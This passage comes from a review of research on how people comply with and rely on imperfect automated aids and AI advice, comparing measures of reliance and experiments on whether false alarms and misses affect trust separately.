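Zero is the same midpoint as in Meyer and Kuchar's example, and a negative value means that the person needs less evidence to answer "threat". Compliance and reliance are the distances from the unaided threshold:

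- Compliance = c baseline − c alert
- Reliance = c no-alert − c baseline

The figures below are invented.

| | Person's hit rate | Person's false-positive rate | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 80% | 20% | 0 |
| After a "threat" cue | 95% | 48% | −0.80 |
| After a "no threat" cue | 63% | 9% | 0.50 |

This person's compliance is 0.80 and their reliance is 0.50. Their sensitivity, d′, is about 1.7 in every row, so the cues have changed how readily they answer "threat" but not how well they tell threats from non-threats. The two scores add up to 1.30, which is the distance between the two aided thresholds. The baseline cancels out of this sum, as it does in the index based on agreement, so you can't tell from the total which cue had more effect.

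The unaided baseline has to come from people with as much practice as those using the cues. Wiczorek and colleagues alternated two unaided blocks of 40 trials with two aided blocks of 100. Among students with the less accurate cues, unaided d′ rose from 0.98 in the first block to 1.41 in the third. If the baseline had been taken only at the start, an improvement from practice would have looked like a benefit of the cues. Practice could distort the threshold measure in the same way.

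Small samples are a harder problem to fix. In the system with a PPV of 90% and an NPV of 75%, a block of 100 trials contained about 38 "threat" cues, of which only about four were false alarms. A student's false-positive rate after a "threat" cue therefore depends on about four answers per block. If all four are "threat", the rate is 100% and the formula gives an infinite result. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the usual remedy, which is to add 0.5 to the number of "threat" answers and 1 to the number of trials. Four out of four then becomes 90%, and three out of four becomes 70%. But changing that one answer still moves c by 0.38, nearly half of the compliance score in the example above. Averages over a group of 15 students vary less.

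The measure also cannot distinguish a shifted threshold from random deference to the cue, the alternative that Bartlett and McCarley considered.

### Changes from a first answer to a final one

In most recent research on human-AI decision making, people give an answer, see the AI's prediction and can then revise their answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces this approach to research on human advice, in which a "judge" makes the decision after hearing from an "advisor". In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used two or more steps.

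The basic measure is the switch fraction, which is the number of times people switch to the AI's answer divided by the number of times they first disagreed with it. It can be calculated for each prediction:

- Compliance = switches from "safe" to "threat" / threat predictions that followed a first answer of "safe"
- Reliance = switches from "threat" to "safe" / safe predictions that followed a first answer of "threat"

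Each person's first answer serves as the baseline for the same case, so someone who ignores the AI scores zero on both. If the answers are numbers, researchers can use the weight of advice, for which Campagner and colleagues give this formula:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| / |advice − first answer|

An officer who first estimates a 20% chance of a threat, then sees the AI's estimate of 80% and settles on 50%, has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

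People who agree with the AI from the start have no answer to switch, although the prediction may still make them more confident. Asking for a first answer also changes the task. An officer who relies on a green label may not look at the image, but this procedure makes the officer judge every bag before the label appears. It can therefore show whether a prediction of safety changes an officer's mind, but not whether it would lead the officer to skip the image.

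If participants didn't answer before seeing the AI's prediction, a separate group that never sees it can supply the baseline. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses this method for some of its data. Suppose that 40% of people who never saw the AI's prediction disagree with it on a particular case, but only 10% of those who saw it do. The prediction has removed 30 of a possible 40 percentage points of disagreement, which gives an acceptance rate of 75%. If the group that saw the prediction disagrees with it more than the baseline group does, the method sets the rate to zero. This probably inflates the average, because even if the AI had no effect, chance would make some rates positive and others negative, and only the negative ones would become zero.

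### What pooled measures lose

Many current measures record only whether a person's first answer, the AI's prediction and the person's final answer were each right, and combine the results. The names of these measures use "reliance" in its broad sense. Raees and Papangelis collect the main measures.

| Measure | Calculation | Studies using it (of 22) |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Right first answers changed to wrong ones because of the AI / all initial disagreements | 13 |
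| Under-reliance | Wrong final answers despite right advice / all initial disagreements | 8 |
| Relative AI reliance (correct AI reliance) | Switches to right advice / cases with a wrong first answer and right advice | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers kept / cases with a right first answer and wrong advice | 9 |

Researchers define these terms differently. In the traditional view, as described in Raees and Papangelis's comparison of definitions, any acceptance of wrong advice is over-reliance, even if the person's first answer was also wrong. The formula in the table counts only changes from a right answer to a wrong one.

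None of these measures depends on whether the AI predicted threat or safety. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) also classifies patterns of reliance by whether each judgment was right or wrong. But when it compares the accuracy of people and AI, it treats detecting a disease and ruling one out as separate abilities.

An invented example shows what this can hide. Two officers each disagree with the scanner on 100 bags in their first answers. On 50 bags, the officer says "safe" and the scanner says "threat". On the other 50, it is the reverse. The scanner is right on 25 bags in each set, so 50 of the 100 bags hold threats. One officer is cautious and opens all 100 bags, and the other is lenient and opens none.

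| | Cautious officer | Lenient officer |
|---|---|---|
| Switch fraction | 50% | 50% |
| Over-reliance | 25% | 25% |
| Under-reliance | 25% | 25% |
| Relative AI reliance | 50% | 50% |
| Relative self-reliance | 50% | 50% |
| Switches after "threat" | 100% | 0% |
| Switches after "safe" | 0% | 100% |
| Threats missed | 0 | 50 |
| Needless searches | 50 | 0 |

The officers have identical scores on all five pooled measures, and each gives the right final answer on half of the disputed bags, but one finds every threat and the other misses them all.

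*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Guo and colleagues, deals with part of the problem by taking the stakes into account. Guo and colleagues object to the idea that following wrong advice is always over-reliance. Someone who copies a 90% accurate AI every time will follow all of its errors, but may have no better policy available. Guo and colleagues calculate the reliance level only from cases in which the AI and the person first disagree:

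reliance level = P(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's first answer)

The appropriate level of reliance is that of a rational decision-maker who sees the same information and must choose between the two answers. A person over-relies if their level is higher and under-relies if it is lower.

Guo and colleagues then divide the person's shortfall into two parts, using four expected scores. R is the score of the rational decision-maker, and B is the person's actual score. R₀ is the score of the better of two fixed policies, always choosing the AI's answer or always choosing one's own. Rₘ is the score of someone who follows the AI as often as this person does, but in the best-chosen cases.

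- Reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀), the cost of following the AI too often or too rarely
- Discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀), the cost of following it on the wrong cases

Suppose the penalty is 10 points for a missed threat and 1 for a needless search, and the images give no further help with the disputed bags. The rational policy is to open them all, which loses 50 points. Either fixed policy leads to 25 misses and 25 needless searches, and loses 275.

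| Policy for the disputed bags | Reliance level | Cost | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open all (cautious officer) | 50% | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Always follow the scanner | 100% | 275 | 1 | 0 |
| Open none (lenient officer) | 50% | 500 | 0 | 2 |

Unlike the pooled measures, the framework detects the lenient officer's poor performance, but it classifies the whole loss as a failure to discriminate between cases. The lenient officer's reliance level equals the appropriate level, because never accepting a threat prediction and always accepting a safe one averages 50%. Calculating the level separately for each type of prediction would reveal the mistake, because the rational officer switches after every disputed threat prediction and no disputed safe one, while the lenient officer does the opposite.

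## Do false alarms and misses have separate effects?

A rational user would respond to extra false alarms mainly by complying less, and to extra misses mainly by relying less. The independence hypothesis is that real users follow this pattern, with false alarms reducing only their compliance and misses reducing only their reliance. Dixon and colleagues trace the hypothesis to Meyer's 2004 paper, which they think implied it without stating it.

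The hypothesis matters because designers usually choose loose thresholds. If it is true, users will doubt the system's alarms but can still do other work while it is silent. If false alarms also reduce reliance, users will keep checking during the silence, and the loose threshold will lose much of its advantage. The officer with the oversensitive scanner would go back to studying green-labeled bags, although hardly any of them hold a threat.

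The term "cry-wolf effect", meaning the loss of compliance after false alarms, goes back to Shlomo Breznitz's work in the early 1980s. Intrusion detection systems, which monitor computer networks for attacks, provide ideal conditions for it. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) reports that typically more than 90% of their alarms are false, and as many as 99% for many systems. Under the independence hypothesis, a security analyst who no longer believes these alarms should still believe that the absence of an alarm means there is no attack.

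### Pilots of simulated drones

Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, tested the hypothesis in two experiments. Participants flew a simulated drone, searched the ground for targets and watched gauges for system failures. An aid sounded an alarm when it detected a failure. According to Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, the less reliable aids combined ten correct alarms with either five false alarms or five misses. People with the false-alarm-prone aid handled system failures worse, and people with the miss-prone aid did worse at their other tasks. Dixon and Wickens concluded that the two effects were relatively independent.

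In their later report with McCarley, they saw the same results as weaker evidence for separate effects. Misses had affected only reliance, but false alarms seemed to have affected both compliance and reliance. They could not be sure, because the study had few participants and its measures of the other tasks were insensitive.

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) measured attention more directly by recording the eye movements of 39 student pilots doing much the same tasks. The pilots worked without an aid, with a perfect aid or with one of two imperfect aids. Over ten system failures, the false-alarm-prone aid gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the miss-prone aid gave one false alarm and missed three failures. The experimenters told the pilots which kind of error to expect more often.

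| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking time spent on the gauges in quiet periods | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Looking time spent on the ground image in quiet periods | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Delay before first look at the gauges in busy periods | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Failures detected in busy periods | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

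The delay between the alarm and a pilot's first look at the gauges measures compliance. For pilots without an aid, the delay starts at the failure itself. Pilots with the miss-prone aid looked at the gauges as quickly as those with the perfect aid, so the misses had not made them doubt the alarms. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid took almost as long to look as pilots without an aid.

Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid also seem to have spent longer reading the gauges once they looked. Compared with the perfect aid, this aid delayed their first look by 11.5 seconds and their final response by about 19 seconds. Wickens and colleagues attribute the 7.5-second difference to checking whether the alarm was true. The estimate is rough because the averages for first looks and responses cannot cover the same events. Pilots without an aid took 11.5 seconds to respond on average, which is less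 than their average time to first look.

The time pilots spent looking at the gauges in quiet periods measures reliance. As the hypothesis predicts, pilots with the miss-prone aid looked most. But pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid looked about twice as much as those with the perfect aid, and about as much as those with no aid. Wickens and colleagues suggest that false alarms had made them generally suspicious of the system. A simpler explanation is that the false-alarm-prone aid had also missed one failure in ten, while the perfect aid had missed none, so the pilots had some reason to check.

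### An aid that never misses

Dixon and colleagues avoided this problem in their joystick-and-gauge experiment by giving each imperfect aid only one kind of error. After 20 practice trials, each student completed 80 trials, half of which contained a failure.

| Aid | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct silences | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 100% | 100% |
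| False-alarm-prone | 40 | 0 | 32 | 8 | 56% | 100% |
| Miss-prone | 8 | 32 | 0 | 40 | 100% | 56% |

Both imperfect aids were right on 60% of trials, but one gave only false alarms and the other only missed failures. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid therefore had no need to watch for failures while it was silent. If the hypothesis is correct, they should have kept the drifting ball as steady during these silent periods as students with the perfect aid did.

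| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response time to failures that set off an alarm | 0.91 s | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Tracking error before any failure or alarm | 98 | 131 | 243 | 182 |
| Sensitivity to failures (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

The students without an aid heard no alarms, so their response time is for the corresponding failures.

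The compliance results fit the hypothesis. False alarms made responses to true alarms take about four times as long as with the perfect aid, but misses did not slow them. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to all of its alarms. Both imperfect aids were equally accurate overall, so students' compliance must have depended on something more specific than accuracy.

Misses reduced reliance, as predicted. Students with the miss-prone aid tracked the ball less well and caught 95% of the failures it missed, so they were clearly watching the gauge. But false alarms also appeared to reduce reliance, which was not predicted. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid tracked no better than those with the miss-prone aid, and on average somewhat worse. When Dixon and colleagues looked only at trials with no failure and no alarm, students with the false-alarm-prone aid still tracked clearly worse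 than students with the perfect aid.

The two lowest tracking errors in the 2006 technical report were 131 with the perfect aid and 98 with no aid. These figures may have been swapped, because the report also says that the perfect aid may have improved tracking, which would require a smaller error than with no aid. Either way, the error with the false-alarm-prone aid was nearly twice 131.

That error is also higher than a loss of reliance alone would produce. Students without an aid had to watch the gauge themselves on every trial. A student who stopped trusting the aid's silence altogether would have to do the same, and should track about as well as they did. The students with false alarms either checked the gauge even more than students with no aid, or something else disturbed their tracking, such as the frequent alarms. Tracking error may therefore overstate how much reliance they lost.

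The false-alarm-prone aid did more harm overall. Students who used it were worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with the miss-prone aid or no aid. But each group had only eight students, and the miss-prone group had seven after Dixon and colleagues excluded one for very poor tracking. Groups of this size are enough to detect a large effect of false alarms on tracking, but a small effect of misses on compliance could have gone unnoticed.

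### Aids that make both kinds of error

In *Effects of response bias and judgment framing on operator use*, Rice and McCarley (2011) studied an automated aid in a target-detection task. According to Wiczorek and colleagues, false alarms again lowered both compliance and reliance, while misses lowered only reliance. But here too, one of the aid's two predictions was always right.

Perfect predictions may be a special case. If an alarm has never been wrong, a user can act on it at once, whatever they think of the rest of the system. Misses might still reduce compliance with alarms that are sometimes wrong. To test this, Wiczorek and colleagues used cues that produced both false alarms and misses in their digit-search experiment with 60 students. They varied one predictive value at a time and held the other at 90%.

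| PPV | NPV | Overall accuracy | Share of red cues | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 81% | 38% | Compliance present |
| 90% | 95% | 92% | 53% | Compliance about the same |
| 75% | 90% | 81% | 62% | No reliance |
| 95% | 90% | 92% | 47% | Reliance present |

Raising the NPV from 75% to 95% made no detectable difference to compliance, measured as a shift from the students' unaided threshold. Raising the PPV by the same amount made a large difference to reliance. With a PPV of 75%, students who saw a green cue answered as if they had seen no cue, although 90% of the green cues were correct. Wiczorek and colleagues conclude that reliance seems to require a fairly high PPV, whereas compliance does not need a high NPV.

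False alarms and misses were equally easy to see in this experiment, because every trial showed a red or green cue and every answer received feedback. The experiment therefore also answers the objection to the earlier ones that people simply notice false alarms more easily than misses.

But changing the PPV also changed the cues' overall accuracy, which the 2012 paper does not discuss. Half of the images contained the target, so for the cues to have a PPV of 75% and an NPV of 90%, about 62% of them had to be red. That makes the system right 81% of the time (0.62 × 0.75 + 0.38 × 0.90). With a PPV of 95%, it was right 92% of the time. Students may have relied on the green cues more because the whole system was more accurate, without paying particular attention to false alarms.

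Accuracy cannot explain all of these results, because it also rose from 81% to 92% in the other half of the experiment, where compliance stayed the same. It might still explain reliance. Comparing reliance between the two systems that were right 81% of the time could test this. If only accuracy affects reliance, students should rely equally little on both. But the 2012 paper gives reliance scores only for the groups whose PPV varied.

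A new experiment could separate PPV from accuracy by changing the base rate. Suppose two aids both have an NPV of 95%. One predicts a threat in 20% of cases and has a PPV of 75%, and the other predicts a threat in 10% of cases and has a PPV of 55%. Both are right 91% of the time. If people relied less on the aid with the lower PPV, a difference in accuracy could not be the reason. The base rates would be 19% and 10%, so each aid would need its own unaided baseline.

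Each comparison also involved only 30 students, 15 per group. PPV had a significant effect on reliance and NPV had no significant effect on compliance, but showing that the first effect is larger would require a direct test of the difference. The journal version, *Measures of Reliance and Compliance in Aided Visual Scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, 2014), offers some further support for the asymmetry. It found the asymmetry in response times as well as in thresholds, though not in subjective estimates.

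### Evidence for separate effects

The clearest support for the independence hypothesis comes from Chancey and Handley's experiment, which was larger than any of these. Their 88 participants flew a flight simulation while dealing with a signaling system as a second task. The system was prone to false alarms for some participants and to misses for others. Everyone used it at both 90% and 60% reliability.

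In the dissertation *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, Chancey (2016) reports that false alarms and misses had separate effects. Lower reliability reduced compliance only among people whose system was prone to false alarms, and it reduced reliance only among people whose system was prone to misses.

This counts against the idea that reliance simply follows overall accuracy. The false-alarm-prone system's accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, but people's reliance on it did not detectably change. In the digit-search experiment, accuracy differed by only 11 percentage points between cases where people showed some reliance and cases where they showed none. However, the results do not fully support the hypothesis, because Chancey's analysis of trust suggested that false alarms can affect reliance indirectly.

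In other experiments, false alarms seem to leave reliance intact or even increase it, but most of those experiments also changed the rate of misses. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots performed a joystick task while a traffic display warned of possible collisions. In one experiment, the display gave ten false alarms and missed ten conflicts among 80 aircraft. In another, it used a looser threshold and gave 16 false alarms but missed only four conflicts. With the looser threshold, the pilots complied less with the warnings but did better on the joystick task.

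This does not necessarily contradict the joystick-and-gauge experiment, in which false alarms made tracking worse. The looser threshold lowered the PPV only from 78% to 72%, while it raised the NPV from 71% to 82%, which gave the pilots a good reason to rely more on silence. Even if false alarms reduced reliance somewhat, the reduction in misses could have outweighed that effect. Wickens and Colcombe also point out that a looser threshold has opposing effects on a second task, because people need to check less during silence but alarms interrupt them more often.

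Schuler's own experiment has a similar limitation. It gave 125 university students a joystick task and an aid that announced whether threats were present in a set of images. To look at the images, students had to switch away from the joystick display, which lost them points. All five versions of the aid detected 80% of threats and wrongly flagged 40% of safe cases, but the base rate ranged from 10% to 50%. As the base rate increased, the PPV rose from 18% to 67% and the NPV fell from 96% to 75%.

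In the last quarter of the experiment, students whose aid had a PPV of 18% accepted 66% of its safe predictions without looking at the images, while students whose aid had a PPV of 67% accepted 40%. This suggests that reliance does not always require a high PPV. But only one case in ten contained a threat for the students with the 18% aid, and a student who ignored the aid and concentrated on the joystick would also have appeared to rely on it. The experiment had no unaided group to show how common this was.

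Schuler concludes that students adjusted to the PPV and the NPV independently, but the study cannot establish this because the two values always moved in opposite directions. Schuler's meta-analysis of 22 studies confirms that compliance responds to PPV and reliance to NPV. Unchecked compliance rose by 0.74 percentage points for each additional point of PPV, and unchecked reliance rose by 0.89 points for each additional point of NPV. But the meta-analysis cannot establish independence either, because it did not test whether compliance also responds to NPV or reliance to PPV.

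People may be especially sensitive to misses. Schuler describes a simulated chemical plant experiment by Gérard and Manzey (2010) that also varied the base rate. Unchecked compliance fell by roughly 25% when the PPV dropped from 90% to 70%, and unchecked reliance fell by the same amount when the NPV dropped only from 98% to 93%. In this design, a lower NPV came with a higher PPV, so more accurate alarms evidently did not make up for a few more misses.

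### Why the experiments disagree

Four of the experiments tested whether each kind of error affects the other behaviour and reported enough detail for comparison.

| Experiment | Did misses lower compliance? | Did false alarms lower reliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone simulation with eye tracking, 39 pilots | No detectable effect | Probably: more looks at the gauges |
| Joystick and gauge, 32 students | No detectable effect | Yes: worse tracking during silence |
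| Digit search, 60 students | No detectable effect | Yes: no reliance at a PPV of 75% |
| Flight simulation, 88 participants | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

The studies agree that people still comply promptly with a system's alarms when they know it sometimes misses threats. They disagree about whether false alarms affect reliance, and their designs differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

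The answer depends partly on how reliance is measured. In the joystick-and-gauge experiment, students with the false-alarm-prone aid left the key alone on 92% of correctly silent trials, compared with 93% for students with the perfect aid. A difference appeared only in the tracking task. If the experiment had recorded only whether students pressed the key during silence, it would have supported the independence hypothesis.

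The number of alarms also differed in the same experiment. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid may have watched the gauge because an alarm was almost certain to come and they would soon have to judge it. That would worsen their tracking without reducing their trust in the aid's silence. They also had only eight silent trials in which to see that silence was trustworthy, though they could have learned this from the 40 failures, all of which the aid announced.

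Interruptions cannot explain the digit-search results, because those students had no second task and saw a cue before every image. Overall accuracy could explain both these results and the tracking results, since the false-alarm-prone aid was right on 60% of trials and the perfect aid on all of them. But it doesn't explain why reliance did not fall in Chancey and Handley's false-alarm-prone group, whose system became 30 percentage points less accurate. None of these explanations fits all the results on its own.

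Whether each person used one version of the aid or two may also matter. Chancey and Handley's participants each used a more reliable and a less reliable system, while participants in the other three experiments each used only one version. Someone who has used the same system with few and with many false alarms may more easily recognise that only its alarms have become worse. None of the four experiments tested this directly. It could be tested by running the same task with both designs.

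The evidence that misses have little or no effect on compliance is therefore much stronger than the evidence that false alarms reduce reliance. The first result held in all four experiments. False alarms can reduce reliance under some conditions, but the two clearest demonstrations each have a plausible alternative explanation, and the largest experiment did not find the effect.

### One process or two

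Even if false alarms reduce both compliance and reliance, while misses reduce only reliance, a single psychological process could produce this pattern. The pattern therefore would not show that compliance and reliance come from two separate processes, with one partly affecting the other.

Imagine that each user has one level of trust in the aid, from 0 to 100, which governs both behaviours. Reliance falls whenever trust falls. Compliance is more robust, perhaps because an alarm is hard to ignore, and it begins to fall only when trust drops below 70. If misses lower trust from 100 to 80 and false alarms lower it to 50, the results would look like this:

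| Aid | Trust | Reliance | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 | Full | Full |
| Miss-prone | 80 | Somewhat reduced | Full |
| False-alarm-prone | 50 | Greatly reduced | Reduced |

Misses appear to affect only reliance, although there is only one kind of trust. Psychologists call it a single dissociation when something affects one measure but not another. Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that their single dissociation is not enough to reject a one-process account.

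The one-process account makes a testable prediction. If compliance and reliance rise and fall with the same level of trust, an aid that gets less compliance than another cannot also get more reliance. In the table, the false-alarm-prone aid does worse than the miss-prone aid on both.

A single level of trust would raise or lower compliance and reliance together, but in the eye-tracking results they moved in opposite directions. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alarm, compared with 4 seconds for pilots with the miss-prone aid, so they complied less. However, they spent 11% of their looking time on the gauges during quiet periods, compared with 19% for the other group, so they relied on the aid more.

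The students' answers in the joystick-and-gauge experiment show the same reversal. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid agreed with fewer true alarms than students with the miss-prone aid (93% against 100%) but with more correct silences (92% against 82%). The false-alarm group also tracked worse on average, which would fit a single level of trust, but this difference was not statistically significant. Chancey and Handley's results are even harder to explain with the one-process account, because each kind of error reduced one behaviour and left the other unchanged.

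If these results hold, a single overall level of trust does not determine everything people do with an aid. This doesn't show that people have two kinds of trust, because a rational officer who applied the same decision rule to both labels would also comply less after false alarms and rely less after misses.

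## Why false alarms can also weaken trust in safe predictions

In the joystick-and-gauge and digit-search experiments, people seemed to rely less on an aid's safe predictions when it gave more false alarms. A rational officer would have no reason to doubt a scanner's green labels just because many of its red ones are wrong. Researchers have suggested that people may notice false alarms more than misses, lose trust in the whole aid after any error, fear missing a threat, or side with aids whose bias resembles their own.

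### Whether people notice false alarms more

Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are easier to notice than misses. A false alarm makes people look, and they see at once that nothing is wrong. A miss gives them no reason to look, so they may discover it late or never. At a checkpoint, an officer who opens a flagged bag finds the hair dryer that set off the alarm, but nobody opens the green-labeled bag with a knife in it. If this difference causes the asymmetry, the asymmetry should disappear when both kinds of error are equally visible.

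The effect of false alarms on trust did not disappear in the digit-search experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, where feedback on every answer exposed both false alarms and misses. *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2018) also cites earlier evidence that people underuse false-alarm-prone aids more than miss-prone ones, even when the two errors look alike.

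Salience does not explain the joystick-and-gauge results well either. The students knew from the start which kind of error their aid made, and the screen flashed green or red after each trial to show whether their own response had been correct. Those with the miss-prone aid caught 95% of the failures it missed, so they almost certainly noticed its errors. Misses also reduced reliance, which they could not have done if nobody had noticed them. A better explanation would have to show why the misses people noticed made them doubt the aid's silence but not its alarms.

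Wiczorek and colleagues consider a weaker version of the idea, in which people pay closer attention whenever an aid signals a threat. Its false alarms would then be more vivid to them than its misses, even if the display showed both equally prominently. Feedback after each answer does not rule this out. One test would be to ask people afterwards how many errors of each kind they had seen. If they remembered the misses as well as the false alarms, this version would fail too.

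How noticeable an error is may still matter outside the laboratory. An officer at a real checkpoint gets no feedback after each bag and may work for years without learning of a miss.

### One general trust in the aid

Dixon and colleagues also suggest that false alarms lower people's "global trust". On this view, someone annoyed by repeated false alarms decides that the aid is error-prone and stops distinguishing between its predictions of threat and its predictions of safety.

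Someone who knows little about the aid could reasonably infer from its false alarms that its safe predictions are also unreliable. Suppose a new scanner is either good, flagging 95% of threats and 5% of safe bags, or poor, flagging 60% of threats and 40% of safe bags. An officer who sees many false alarms should conclude that the scanner is probably the poor one, which misses 40% of threats. But the same false alarms could come from a sensitive scanner with a low threshold for flagging bags, which would miss almost no threats. The inference is therefore much weaker for people who know which error the aid tends to make, as the students in the joystick experiment did.

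People may also confuse the two error rates. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov (2026) describes earlier results from prediction games that are consistent with people partly failing to distinguish false-positive rates from false-negative rates. Someone who remembers only that a scanner is "often wrong" would doubt both its threat predictions and its safe predictions.

The simplest version of the general-trust explanation is the one-process account, in which a single level of trust determines both compliance and reliance. Stephen Rice examined this account in *Examining single- and multiple-process theories of trust in automation* (2009) using state-trace analysis. In this method, the researcher varies both an aid's accuracy and the kind of error it makes, then plots compliance against reliance for each version of the aid. If this account is correct, all the points must lie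 on a single curve that never falls. The figures below are invented.

| Aid | Accuracy | Compliance | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm-prone | 90% | 85% | 92% |
| False-alarm-prone | 60% | 55% | 80% |
| Miss-prone | 90% | 95% | 85% |
| Miss-prone | 60% | 88% | 60% |

Of the two aids that are right 60% of the time, people comply more with the miss-prone one (88% against 55%) but rely on it less (60% against 80%), and no single level of trust could produce both differences.

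In *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation*, Rice and Hunt (2009) asked participants to decide whether each image in a series contained an enemy target. An aid gave a recommendation before each image. Rice and Hunt compared four theoretical models and concluded that only one with multiple processes explained people's behaviour.

General trust could still be one of those processes. In the table, lower accuracy in the false-alarm-prone aid reduces compliance by 30 percentage points and reliance by 12. We would expect this if reliance depended partly on an overall impression of the aid and partly on how often its safe predictions were right.

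Two experiments suggest how such an impression might form. In Keller and Rice's *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, 36 participants flew a simulated drone while monitoring two gauges, each with its own aid. The aids differed in reliability, but the results suggest that participants did not evaluate them separately. If doubts can spread from one aid to another, they could also spread between two predictions from the same aid. Schwark and Rice found, in *An affect-trust (A-T) model with regards to technological errors*, that people's feelings accounted for almost all of the link between a smoke detector's errors and their trust in it, for both false alarms and misses. Someone annoyed by a smoke detector's false alarms would probably also trust it less when it is silent.

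But if people form a general impression of the system, misses should also reduce compliance, and none of the four main experiments detected this. The explanation therefore needs a further assumption, such as that false alarms damage general trust more than misses do. The evidence for this assumption is poor. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, a study of software that helps people find mines, found that changing the balance between false alarms and misses did not affect trust when overall reliability stayed the same. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* interprets earlier research as showing the opposite, that false alarms usually reduce trust less than misses. That study was about pill dispensing, where a false alarm is a minor disruption but a miss can mean that a patient gets the wrong drug.

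### Fear of missing a threat

Another explanation for the asymmetry is that the two behaviours lead to different mistakes. Complying with a false alarm means taking an unnecessary action, while relying on a wrong safe prediction means missing a threat. If people fear missing a threat more, any doubt about the aid may stop them relying on it, whether false alarms or misses caused the doubt. They would keep complying until the alarms became much worse. Wiczorek and colleagues raise this possibility and note that it would fit the chemical-plant experiment by Gérard and Manzey, in which a small fall in NPV reduced reliance as much as a larger fall in PPV reduced compliance.

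If this explanation is right, people should doubt safe predictions more than threat predictions even when both are equally accurate, and the gap should widen when a miss seems more serious. Wiczorek and Meyer tested both ideas in their 2016 digit-search experiment, in which students could give up points for a second look. Half of the students thought of the task as cancer screening with an alarm system, which showed red "target" and green "no target" cues. The other half thought they were sorting tissue into two types with a decision aid, which showed dark blue "tissue A" and light blue "tissue B" cues. A grid counted as tissue A if it contained a 3. Students lost the same number of points for either kind of mistake, so the scoring gave them no reason to fear misses more than false alarms.

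Each student used one of three aids.

| Aid | PPV | NPV | Second looks, cancer screening | Second looks, tissue sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 80% | More after "no target" | More after "tissue B" |
| False-alarm-prone | 60% | 80% | Frequent after both cues | Much rarer, with little difference between cues |
| Miss-prone | 80% | 60% | More after "no target" | More after "tissue B" |

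Overall, students took a second look significantly more often after cues that predicted no target than after cues that predicted one. Differences in accuracy cannot explain this, because the PPV and the NPV both averaged 73% across the three aids. Even with the neutral aid, whose two predictions were equally accurate, students on average checked the safe predictions more often. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people may find a PPV of 80% good enough but an NPV of 80% too low. They recommend that future experiments use neutral aids with predictive values of at least 95%.

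The cancer-screening story also increased second looks, more for safe predictions than for threat predictions. Both results fit a fear of missing a threat.

The search task itself could make people check safe predictions more. Students can confirm a "target" cue as soon as they spot a 3, but a "no target" cue is harder to confirm at a glance because they may have overlooked a 3. This would explain why students also checked "tissue B" cues more often, although neither type of tissue sounded dangerous. Wiczorek and Meyer acknowledge that the tissue task was still a search for a target, but they think students may have been avoiding omissions there too. Difficulty alone does not explain why the cancer story widened the gap, so fear probably contributed to the wider gap. A fairer comparison would give people something to find in both cases, for example by asking whether each grid contains a 3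 or an 8.

Wiczorek and Meyer also conclude that perceived risk moderates the asymmetry between false alarms and misses. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid often checked both types of cue in the cancer version, as if false alarms had made them doubt the safe predictions too, and checked much less in the tissue version. But the three-way interaction between the story, the aid and the type of cue was not significant, so the experiment did not show that risk changed the asymmetry. The students with the false-alarm-prone aid did respond to the story, but that result combines both types of cue.

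The data do not clearly establish an asymmetry in second looks either. If false alarms had made students doubt safe predictions, but misses had not made them doubt threat predictions, the balance of second looks between the two cues should have differed across aids. That interaction was not significant, but with only 12 students for each combination of aid and story, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

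A later experiment gives less support to fear as an explanation. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019), 80 students judged from the length of a bar whether a product was faulty. Each student had an aid that was right equally often when it predicted a fault and when it predicted no fault, either 90% or 70% of the time. Wiczorek and Meyer measured how far each kind of prediction shifted the students' thresholds for calling a product faulty.

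| Aid and feedback | Compliance | Reliance |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, with feedback | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 90%, without feedback | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 70%, with feedback | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 70%, without feedback | 0.5 | 0.2 |

If reliance were generally more fragile than compliance, it should have been lower, especially with the poorer aid. Average reliance was lower in three of the four groups, but the overall difference was not significant. Passing a faulty product is not very frightening, though, so fear may still weaken reliance when a miss could cost a life.

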